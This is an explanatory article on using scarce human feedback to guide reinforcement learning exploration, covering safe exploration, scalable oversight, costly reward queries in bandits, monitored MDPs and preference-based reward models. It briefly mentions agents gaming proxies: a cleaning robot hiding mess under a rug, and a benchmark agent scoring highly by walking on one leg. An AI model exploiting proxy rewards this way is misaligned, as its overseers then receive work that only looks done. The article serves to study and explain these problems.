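# Using limited human feedback to guide reinforcement learning exploration in the real world

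## What is the problem, and why is human feedback expensive?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers later. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, and robots that walk. It is much harder to use when the trials happen in the real world, where some mistakes do lasting damage, and when only a person can tell whether a trial went well.

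### Learning by trial

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulties with a fictional office-cleaning robot, which can also be used to explain the basic terms. The robot is the agent, the system that chooses actions and learns from their results. The state is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot is, what is on the floor and how full the bucket is. The robot gets only an observation, which is whatever its cameras and sensors pick up, and this may not include a phone under a newspaper. An action is one thing the robot can do next, such as driving forward or lowering the mop. After each action, the robot receives a reward, a number that might be 1 for a clean patch of floor and −10 for a broken vase.

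The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as one evening's cleaning, after which someone returns the office to its starting condition. The goal of training is to find a policy that earns a high total reward. This total is usually r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives earlier rewards more weight.

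A robot that always did what looks best would never find out whether something else works better. If mopping in straight lines earns a fair reward on the first attempt, it will mop in straight lines forever. So it has to explore, which means taking actions that do not look best in order to learn from them. In a common method called epsilon-greedy, the robot follows its best guess most of the time and picks an action at random with a small probability ε. Another method, R-max, assumes that every action the robot has not yet tried enough earns the highest possible reward, which leads the robot towards whatever it knows least about.

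Neither exploration method can do much harm in a video game, where the agent loses some points and then starts a new episode. In an office, epsilon-greedy exploration may eventually put the wet mop into an electrical outlet, and R-max will rate the untried outlet as one of the most promising places in the room. More sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer. Amodei and colleagues warned that coherently following one bad plan over many steps could do more harm than scattered random moves.

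The problem appears on a small scale in *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), which describes a four-legged robot, with about $2,200 of parts, that learns to walk from its own physical experience in roughly an hour. Its observation is 24 numbers, mostly joint angles and speeds. Its actions are position commands for eight joints, and its reward is the distance it has moved in the wanted direction since the previous step. One of the two learning algorithms the team ran normally begins with 5,000 random steps. The team cut these to 2,000, about four minutes of random movement, partly because random actions could damage the robot. A leg still broke during one run, though a missing screw may have contributed, and the repair took less than ten minutes.

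The Open Ant team dealt with dangerous exploration mainly through hardware, giving the robot large motors for its size and joints that cannot drive the legs into each other. This is sensible for a 1.2-kilogram robot in its own arena, but it would not protect an office or the people in it.

### Safe exploration and scalable oversight

Using limited human feedback to guide exploration involves two of the five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One is safe exploration, which means learning by trial without causing serious or irreversible harm. Engineers often handle this by programming in the cases to avoid. For example, a robot helicopter can override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. For an agent that runs a power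 grid or searches a disaster site, there are probably too many possible catastrophes for anyone to list.

Scalable oversight concerns where the reward comes from. It means supervising an AI system well when human judgement is scarce or the work is hard for people to judge. The office's owner wants the cleaning robot to produce a result they would still be happy with after inspecting it closely for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training episode. Training therefore relies on a proxy, an easily measured signal used in place of the owner's judgement, such as whether any dirt is visible. Because proxies diverge from the real goal, a robot rewarded for the absence of visible dirt can push the mess under a rug. The robot should also throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. Asking people what they have lost is a good check, but the robot can do it only occasionally.

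An obvious safeguard is to have the agent check with a person before it tries anything that might be unsafe. Amodei and colleagues listed this among the approaches to safe exploration, but noted that it raises the problem of scalable oversight, because the agent may need to take too many exploratory actions for people to review, or take them too fast for people to judge. For example, in the runs with the algorithm described above, the Open Ant robot received a new command every 0.12 seconds, so an 80-minute run held about 40,000 actions. A person who needed three seconds to approve each one would take about 33 hours, 25 times as long as the run itself.

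An agent that asks for human feedback therefore needs two abilities. It has to tell risky actions from safe ones, so that it asks only about the risky ones. This is difficult because exploration takes the agent to the places where its predictions are worst. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Standing still is not always safe. Amodei and colleagues note, in another context, that a sudden stop may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

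Driverless taxis are a working example of asking and waiting, although the cars are not exploring in the sense used above. According to Waymo's letter to the US Senate, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), a car sends a request to remote staff when it meets an ambiguous situation, keeps driving while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone replies. Several companies design their cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically at the side of the road, if contact with the staff fails. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report on the industry from the same office, objects that this assumes the car can get to the roadside without help.

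### Why old feedback goes stale

In image classification, people label a set of pictures once, and every later model trains on the same labels. *Efficient feedback*, an Arbital essay by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, explains why scarce human judgements can't be reused this way to train a system that acts. When the range of possible outputs is large, a judgement about one system's output is of little use for training another. A system that acts also changes its surroundings, so different policies end up in different situations. For example, ratings of a beginner robot that keeps bumping into desks don't show whether a skilled one should tidy the papers on top of them.

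Christiano gives the example of a program that answers questions. If it is trained on a database of human answers, it gets no credit for any answer unlike the stored one. It also learns to imitate people even when it would do better to use plain, mechanical language or admit ignorance. Having people score the program's own answers fixes both problems, but the answers change as the program learns, so people must keep scoring new ones.

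In the essay, Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict human ratings and letting it supply most of the training signal while both systems keep learning. He was unsure whether the evaluator should produce scores or comparisons. The advantage of comparisons is that the standard can become stricter as the system improves, without anyone readjusting a scale. He also recommended focusing human attention on the cases most likely to be informative (active learning) and using the plentiful unlabelled data.

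Experiments have supported the claim about stale feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried training an evaluator of this kind, now usually called a reward model, only on comparisons from the beginning of the run. The reward model captured only part of the goal, so in the game Pong the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally endlessly.

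Language models show the same pattern. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write short stories, with a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. Training against a weak evaluator that received no expert feedback raised the expert's scores, then lowered them within a few hundred steps. At its peak, this training recovered 8% of the improvement from having the expert grade everything. When they retrained the evaluator at intervals on fresh expert judgements, they recovered around 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of it with 3 times fewer.

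Active learning did less well in the same study. Ye and Benton tested two rules for selecting difficult cases as prompt examples, and neither produced a better evaluator than random selection. Their expert was a machine, so the savings are measured in judgements, not in human working hours.

### Four costs of a human judgement

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from people in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and found that the studies most often measured feedback by the number of feedback points. A count is easy to report, but it lumps together quite different burdens: the time a person needs to answer, the time spent watching, the delay before the answer arrives, and the expertise a useful answer requires.

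The time a person takes to answer a query is the simplest part of the burden to measure. *Beyond Labels* (2026), a study of how to choose queries economically, defines the cost of a query as the number of seconds a person is expected to need to answer it. Answers can take from a few seconds to more than an hour. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two video clips, each one to two seconds long. Choosing between two long written answers took 419 seconds in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Labelling robot video took between 1.1 and 2.6 minutes per minute of footage in *Grana* (2026), depending on what the annotators had to mark. In *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), professionals compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour. A budget of 700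 queries could therefore take less than an hour of human time or several months of it.

When a person must watch a robot train, an hour of training takes an hour of their time, even if they spend only two minutes making corrections. Many robot-learning systems rely on a supervisor to decide when to take over, and *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this requires continuous monitoring and does not extend to several robots at once. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, note that fatigue also limits how long such training can continue. For these reasons, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends measuring the capability gained per human-hour, along with how often people take over and how many safety incidents occur.

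If the agent asks for feedback, nobody has to watch it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, too few to monitor every car continuously. But feedback may be less informative when people don't choose when to give it. In a virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and judged whether it kept enough distance. Some could give feedback whenever they liked, while the others got a prompt after every third crate the robot delivered. The prompted group gave more answers, 9.2 per person against 5.2, with no credible difference in mental effort, but the unprompted answers were a much better guide to how safe people felt. Among the prompted answers, 93% were favourable, perhaps because the question came just as the robot had finished a job.

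Delay matters because the situation can change while a machine waits for an answer. Waymo's signals take a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. A complete answer takes seconds, since a person has to look at the scene and decide, and queues can make the wait far longer. In December 2025 a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day. They also sent a spike of requests for confirmation, which created a backlog that delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Any group of learning agents that shares a few supervisors runs the same risk, because an unfamiliar event tends to make them all need the same help at once.

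Requiring expertise limits who can give feedback, and it doesn't guarantee that the feedback is good. The professional graders in *GDPval* agreed with one another only 71% of the time. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of steering robots remotely supervised a simulated robot and took over when it seemed to be failing. Their action had a higher estimated long-run value than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so an agent that copied every correction would learn many mistakes. Bad advice can also be dangerous. Waymo certifies its staff separately for each type of request, yet a federal investigation cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that one of its cars passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave wrong information.

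### Costly in labels, or costly in damage

Researchers also use "costly exploration" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Sometimes they mean that exploration uses up labels. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) addresses this problem. In a simulated maze, its method reached 90% of the performance possible with full feedback while using about 30 times fewer reward labels than uniform selection, but about 20 times more computation. A wrong turn in that maze harms nothing, so labels are the only thing that needs to be saved.

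In other work, the problem is physical damage. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a recovery controller to try to reduce the number of times a robot falls while it learns. Its experiments were all in simulation, and it states that the method does not replace human supervision or emergency stops.

A method can use few human labels and still explore unsafely, or the reverse. An agent can make up for a wasted query by asking one fewer later, whereas a single fall down the stairs may end the training. Feedback about safety is also more urgent. A person can look at the floor the next morning to judge whether straight lines or circles clean it better, but must answer a question about the wet mop and the electrical outlet before the arm moves.

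## When is a human judgement worth its price?

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot has time to grade only one evening in ten, but the robot has to clean well on all of them. Researchers call this semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a fraction of its episodes but its performance counts in every one. The simplest approach is to learn only from the graded evenings, but this is slow. The robot can also use the ungraded evenings to learn how the office works, such as which doors stick and how far the mop drips, and a reward model trained on the graded evenings can estimate the missing grades.

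The owner may grade a random selection of evenings. If the robot can choose the evenings instead, it should ask about those it would learn the most from. If every grade has a price, it also has to decide when to stop asking.

### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied the version with a price. At every step the agent picks an action and decides whether to pay a query cost c to see the reward for it. The aim is to maximise total reward minus total query cost. Rewards count even when the agent doesn't pay to see them, just as a vase stays broken whether or not anyone tells the robot what it was worth. (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, studied the reverse case, where the reward is free but the agent pays to see the state.)

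For simplicity, Krueger and colleagues assumed that the human answers immediately and that the agent can ask only about its current action, not past or imagined ones. They acknowledged that keeping a person on call to answer immediately is itself expensive.

A judgement is worth buying only if it might change what the agent does later, so the goal is not to learn the whole reward function. The judgement's value of information is how much the agent can expect it to improve later reward. This is hard to calculate even in the simplest setting, the multi-armed bandit, where the situation never changes and the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions ("arms"), each with its own unknown average reward. The cleaning robot faces a bandit if it has to pick one of three detergents every evening and the owner charges c to say how clean the floor is.

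Krueger and colleagues measured performance over n rounds by the expected regret:

Regretₙ = E[ Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ) ]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over chance, and the sum runs over all n rounds. The formula therefore compares the agent with someone who knew the best detergent from the start and never had to ask.

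In an ordinary bandit, where observing rewards has no query cost, the best achievable worst-case regret grows in proportion to n^(1/2). With a query cost, it grows in proportion to n^(2/3). The difference comes from the loss incurred in telling two similar arms apart. If their average rewards differ by a gap Δ, this takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations, because averages of noisy rewards settle slowly. In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse arm loses only Δ, so identifying the better arm loses about 1/Δ in total, while staying with the worse arm throughout loses nΔ. The hardest gap is Δ = n^(−1/2), where these two losses are equal and the regret is about n^(1/2).

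When each observation costs c, telling apart two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ costs about c/Δ², and the price per observation stays the same however similar the arms are. Choosing the worse arm for all n rounds loses nΔ. These two amounts are equal when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), which gives a worst-case regret of about c^(1/3)n^(2/3). Over a million rounds with c = 1, that is on the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 when observations are free.

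Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* that no algorithm can improve on this rate. They also showed that a simple method achieves it. The method runs a standard bandit algorithm, pays for every reward in an opening stretch of length proportional to (n/c)^(2/3), and then never pays again. If the price of a judgement rises eightfold, this method buys a quarter as many and its regret bound doubles. If the job lasts a thousand times as long, it buys a hundred times as many, so the share of rounds with a query falls tenfold.

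Most problems are easier than the worst case. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) presents an algorithm that adapts to the problem and queries on only about log(n) rounds. In *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025) present an algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically if the rewards come from a fixed random source, and at the n^(2/3) rate if an adversary picks them. Their learner has an extra advantage because it can also request the results of actions it did not take.

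The cost of a query matters a good deal even in easy problems. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that with independent arms, regret grows in proportion to log(n), and each inferior arm adds (Δ + c)/Δ² to the multiplier, where Δ is its gap from the best arm and c is the query cost. For a gap of 0.2, an arm adds 55 if the query cost is 2 and 5 if observations are free.

### Why ordinary exploration never asks

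The usual exploration methods can't determine when an agent should query. An optimistic method such as R-max makes the robot try unfamiliar detergents, but using detergent B and querying the result is always worse by exactly c, the price of the query, than using it without querying. This difference remains however optimistic the agent is about detergent B, so it never queries and never learns how well the detergent works.

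Thompson sampling has the same problem. An agent using it draws one plausible version of the world at random from its beliefs, then does whatever would be best in that version. But each version already specifies the rewards, so asking a human about them would add nothing.

Krueger and colleagues explain why an agent stops querying too soon if it greedily pays for one more query only when that query's value exceeds c. Suppose the robot has tried two detergents 20 times each, and the floor passed inspection 12 times with A and 10 times with B. One more success would raise B's average from 0.50 to 0.52, and one more failure would lower A's from 0.60 to 0.57. Neither result would change which detergent looks better, so a single query appears worthless, although twenty more might well reverse the order.

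The agent must therefore consider whole series of queries. With rewards of 0 or 1, an exact solution exists, but the number of possible states of knowledge grows as n^(2K) for K arms and n rounds. For six arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10^48 states. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, approximated the calculation by simulating many possible futures, including future queries, and came close to the optimum on small problems. But the computation is heavy, and Tucker and colleagues note that the bandit tests ran for at most 40 steps.

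### A rule for when to stop

In a bandit, the agent only has to decide when to stop querying. If it doesn't query in one round, it learns nothing and has one fewer round in which to use an answer, so a query that wasn't worth its price in that round can't be worth it in the next.

Schur and colleagues turned this argument into a proof. They start with any policy that spreads its queries over time and move all the queried rounds to the front, in their original order. For the remaining rounds, the new policy repeats one action, picked at random from the original policy's unqueried actions. Its expected regret is no higher than the original's. The proof assumes that average rewards stay fixed and that every round offers the same choice. A robot that encounters a new kind of floor in its third month no longer meets these conditions, so it has a reason to start querying again.

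To decide when to stop, Krueger and colleagues proposed the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of consecutive queries it would take to bring the runner-up's estimated average level with the leader's. It pays for a query only if

c × m < α × (expected regret of committing to the leader now)

where α is a setting that makes the agent more or less willing to ask. If the condition holds, a standard bandit algorithm picks the arm to try. If it doesn't, the agent commits to the leader for all the remaining rounds. The estimate of m is 2 × ((T + 1) × Δ)², rounded up and never less than 1, where T is the number of times the agent has queried the runner-up and Δ is the estimated gap. With several alternatives, the agent uses the one that gives the smallest m.

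For example, if c = 2, α = 1, the runner-up has been queried 4 times and the estimated gap is 0.2, then m = 2 × (5 × 0.2)² = 2, and changing the agent's choice would cost about 4. Suppose that committing now would lose an average of 0.03 per round, allowing for the chance that the runner-up is really better. With 1,000 rounds left, the expected loss is 30, so the agent should query. With 100 rounds left, the expected loss is 3, so the agent should commit. Querying is worthwhile when more than about 133 rounds remain.

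More evidence also makes the agent less likely to ask. If it had queried the runner-up 50 times and still found a gap of 0.2, m would be 209 and changing its decision would cost 418. The expected loss from committing would probably be smaller too, since 50 observations make a mistake less likely.

Krueger and colleagues tested the rule on simulated arms with rewards of 0 or 1, over 10,000 rounds, at query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best of the other methods, but it performed more reliably when the query cost changed. Two of the other methods didn't take the cost into account and sometimes did badly as a result. In a test with six arms and a query cost of 2, the rule had slightly lower average regret than querying for a preset number of rounds. It was also much less sensitive to the choice of α than the other method was to the number of rounds chosen.

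Tucker and colleagues later compared the mind-changing rule with their own method, which requests a judgement only if it lowers an upper bound on future regret by more than c. They tested both on pairs of arms with c = 1, over 1,000 to 100,000 rounds. The mind-changing rule committed earlier and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm. This did little harm when the arms were similar or the run was short. With larger gaps between the arms and longer runs, the mistakes did substantial harm, and the newer method did better.

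The newer method also extends to problems where the situation changes from round to round, so the agent can ask for help with unfamiliar cases and skip the familiar ones. Tucker and colleagues tested it on records from Yahoo's front page, choosing one of 20 articles for each visitor. After subtracting the cost of its labels, it earned as much as a model fitted to all the data for free. Making a fixed number of queries at the start did poorly because it requested more labels than it needed. The labels came from stored data, so the test shows that the agent chose its questions well, but not how people would cope with answering them.

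Using a single price c for every judgement is another simplification, since some judgements take seconds and others more than an hour. Schur and colleagues let the price depend on the action and assumed that similar actions have similar rewards. An agent can then avoid a high-cost question by asking lower-cost ones about similar actions. In one simulation, they raised the price of one action and kept all the others at 1. Their cost-aware algorithm's regret barely changed, while the competing methods' regret rose. The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, because two of the competing methods, both from Tucker and colleagues, assume a uniform price, and Schur and colleagues ran them as if every query had the maximum price.

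### Questions in tasks with many steps

A real robot's actions determine which states it reaches next, so it can save queries in two ways that aren't possible in a bandit problem. Because only the reward is hidden, it can learn where its actions lead before it pays for any human judgements. It can also skip questions about states it will visit whatever it does. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game, so knowing its reward can't help anyone play better.

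They built this idea into a formula for the number of times to query action a in state s:

N(s,a) = k × E × VOI / c

E is the number of episodes left, and VOI is the value of information, here the expected gain per episode from knowing the reward of that action exactly. The constant k controls how readily the agent asks. Suppose knowing whether to tidy the papers on a desk would improve an evening's work by 0.05 on average. With c = 2 and k = 1, the robot should ask 10 times if 400 evenings are left and once if 40 are left.

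To estimate VOI, the agent considers many environments consistent with its beliefs and compares two policies in each, one chosen with knowledge of the reward it might ask about and one chosen without it. The estimate is limited because it treats each reward separately and assumes that a query reveals the reward exactly, although a real query returns one noisy sample. It also ignores how hard a state is to reach.

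The formula is especially useful in an environment called "long-Y", a ten-state corridor that forks at the far end. Every route passes through the corridor, so its rewards add the same amount to every policy, and querying them has zero VOI. Only the two states at the tips of the fork are worth querying. An agent that queries every state a fixed number of times wastes most of its queries on the corridor.

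Krueger and colleagues compared several algorithms in long-Y, a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, and a 4-by-4 grid. Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, with a query cost of 1 or 10. The VOI-based algorithms did best in long-Y, as expected. In the chain and the grid, they lost to a simpler approach that queries every state the same number of times and chooses that number by running simulations before each episode. The VOI agents earned more reward in the chain, but their extra query costs exceeded the extra reward. They also made relatively few queries in the early episodes, when an answer would have been useful for longest.

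At the higher price, an agent that never asked anything did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent's initial beliefs were optimistic enough to get it moving without feedback. The team warned against treating these results as a rigorous test, and the agents knew in advance how their small environments worked. Still, the results support choosing questions state by state and revising the plan as time runs out.

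### When the reward may stay hidden

In active reinforcement learning, the agent incurs a penalty each time it asks for feedback, and it always gets an answer. Real supervision is less dependable because the owner may be in another room, or a sensor may cover only part of the building. A monitored Markov decision process describes such cases. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a sequential task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. Its state might include where the expert is standing, one of its actions might be to ask, and its reward is often negative, to penalize asking.

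At each step, the agent acts on both the environment and the monitor, then sees either the true environment reward or a blank. A hidden reward still counts towards the total, because the task is the same whether or not the supervisor is present. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes this setting from the better-known partially observable problems, in which the agent can't fully see the state.

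*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor. A small coin lies at the left end, close to the start, and a large coin at the far right. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin and not push the button, but the agent must push it at least once to discover this. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and keeps going to the nearer one, because it sees no reward there that would correct its assumption. A reward model that predicts the unseen rewards doesn't solve the problem, because the model stays wrong until the agent explores, and its errors misdirect that exploration.

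Parisi and colleagues separated exploring from reward-seeking. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including the state of the monitor, and picks the least-tried combination as its goal. It then divides the logarithm of the elapsed time by the count for that goal. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best. The agent also learns a separate set of predictions about how to reach each combination quickly. It trains these on whether it has arrived, which it can always observe.

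This agent provably finds the best policy eventually and spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. The proof assumes that every reward is visible under some circumstances and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly. A robot that can fall down the stairs cannot safely meet these conditions, so settings where harm is irreversible need a different theory.

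The team tested the method in small grid worlds with coins, quicksand, toxic clouds and a river current, combining each world with five monitors. One monitor hid non-zero rewards half the time, one deducted 0.2 for each answer, and one worked through a button. Another had several experts, only one of whom was available at any moment, and the last revealed rewards only after a correct sequence of penalised actions. Of the six methods compared, only the new one found the best policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs for every combination. Pure optimism was excellent when the agent could see all rewards and nothing was random, but it failed when rewards were hidden at random.

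Some rewards may never become visible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with three options. Going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. The paper argues that the agent should assume the worst about the left path and take the gold. This policy is minimax-optimal, meaning it is the best policy if every permanently hidden reward is as low as it could be. The agent will therefore miss the treasure chest if there is one.

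An agent that was pessimistic from the start would never find out which rewards it could see if it tried. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between "optimise" episodes, in which the agent assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen, and "observe" episodes, in which it looks for those rewards. An upper estimate of the chance that another attempt will reveal a reward guides this search. After N failures the estimate is 1 − e^(−β/N), where β sets how persistent the agent is. With β = 3 it is 63% after 3 failures, about 10% after 30 and 1% after 300. Observe episodes become rarer as training goes on.

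They also proved the first limit on how many steps such an agent performs noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal policy. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a supervisor answers only one request in twenty, the limit is twenty times higher than if the supervisor answers every request. A separate proof for bandits indicates that no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

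The new algorithm beat the 2024 method in 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it in the other five. Another test used a grid with a treasure chest, a snake and some cells with a penalty of 10 that the agent never saw. The new agent learned to avoid those cells even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 agent kept walking into them because nothing corrected its random initial guess about their value, though Kazemipour and colleagues note that a pessimistic initial guess would eventually have fixed this. When the new agent knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average, which suggests that people should tell a robot when they will be available instead of leaving it to find out.

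This pessimism does not make exploration safe. The observe episodes deliberately send the agent to places whose rewards it has never seen, and it incurs any hidden penalties there. Both algorithms also rely on counting visits to each state, which works in a grid with a few dozen cells. But a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would stay at one.

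## Which behaviours should people be asked to compare?

A robot with a camera can't count its visits to each state, so it needs another way to estimate uncertainty. One way is to train several reward models on the same judgements, since their predictions tend to differ for behaviour unlike anything people have judged.

Most of this work uses preference comparisons, in which a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The owner of the cleaning robot may not know whether a clip of mopping deserves a 6 or a 7, but can easily see in which of two clips the robot leaves streaks.

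### From choices to rewards

A comparison contains no number, so the reward model has to infer rewards from people's choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength w and assumes that option 1 is chosen over option 2 with probability w₁/(w₁ + w₂), so an option three times as strong as the other is chosen three times out of four.

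For video clips, let R be the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for each step of the clip, and let the clip's strength be exp(R). This is always positive, and each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, about 2.7. Putting it into the formula gives

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where 1 ≻ 2 means that the person prefers clip 1. Only the difference in reward matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work in the same way. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes none of the predictions, so comparisons can't show where zero lies on the scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero before the agent used them.

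Training makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the model, by minimising a cross-entropy loss summed over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1) ]

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person called the clips equally good, both are ½. A comparison adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the chosen clip a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave that clip 0.1. Widening the gap between the clips' predicted rewards in favour of the chosen clip lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. If P was already high, the answer changes the model very little, so it matters which pairs people see.

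The formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is far better, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which turns P into 0.9P + 0.05 and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. People may also have biases that a fixed error rate doesn't describe. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, cautions that a reward model may infer preferences poorly if it doesn't account for the kinds of mistakes the teacher makes.

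### What a few hundred comparisons achieved in 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The agent practised, using the reward model's predictions as its reward. People compared clips of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model trained on their answers. The team asked for comparisons most often at the start, then halved the rate each time the total number of steps doubled.

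On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. When the comparisons came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, agents trained with 1,400 of them did slightly better than those trained on the true reward itself. This may be because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success.

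Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a standard agent with access to the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, by comparing 900 pairs of clips in under an hour.

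Clip length affected how productively people spent their time. They spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on, while for longer clips the time they took to answer grew in proportion to the length. The team used the shortest clips for which this was true, because the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame.

At the US minimum wage, 5,000 Atari comparisons would have cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing in a run. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing human feedback further already had diminishing returns. That conclusion was reasonable for untrained people judging two-second clips, but not for experts who need an hour per comparison.

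### Getting more out of each answer

At the start of training, an agent moves at random, so the first comparisons ask people to choose between two kinds of twitching. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent practise alone for 10,000 steps before asking for any feedback. During this time it earned an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here sₖ is the k-th nearest neighbour of the state s among the states the agent has stored, so a state far from everything the agent has seen gets the highest reward. The first clips people saw already showed varied and coherent movements.

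Lee and colleagues also compared random selection of queries with two selective rules. One favoured pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed, and the other favoured pairs whose predicted outcome was closest to 50–50. Both rules beat random selection when a four-legged robot learned to walk, but neither helped on two simpler tasks.

The method also reuses old experience. An agent can store its past steps and learn from them many times, but the stored rewards come from earlier, worse versions of the reward model. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from recent steps, which wastes the rest. Lee and colleagues kept every step and recalculated its reward whenever the reward model changed. When the owner says that streaks are bad, the cleaning robot can then learn from all the streaks it has already left. This reduces the number of trials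 needed as well as the number of answers, which is valuable if the trials happen in a real building.

With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched an agent with access to the true reward on three walking and running tasks. A new version of the 2017 method, given up to 2,100 comparisons, still performed worse than its learning algorithm could with the true reward. The researchers also made comparisons themselves, and taught Hopper a backflip with 50 of them, while the 2017 work used 900. With 200 comparisons, they taught a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, whereas an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned top scores by walking on one.

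Solitary practice uses no human answers, but in an office a reward for unfamiliar states would be as dangerous as R-max.

In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) trained the reward model on bad behaviour before asking people anything. They recorded 50,000 steps of an agent acting at random and labelled every step with the lowest possible reward. After training the reward model on these labels, they added the same steps to the agent's stored experience and let it learn and act for a while, so that people's first comparisons would cover new behaviour.

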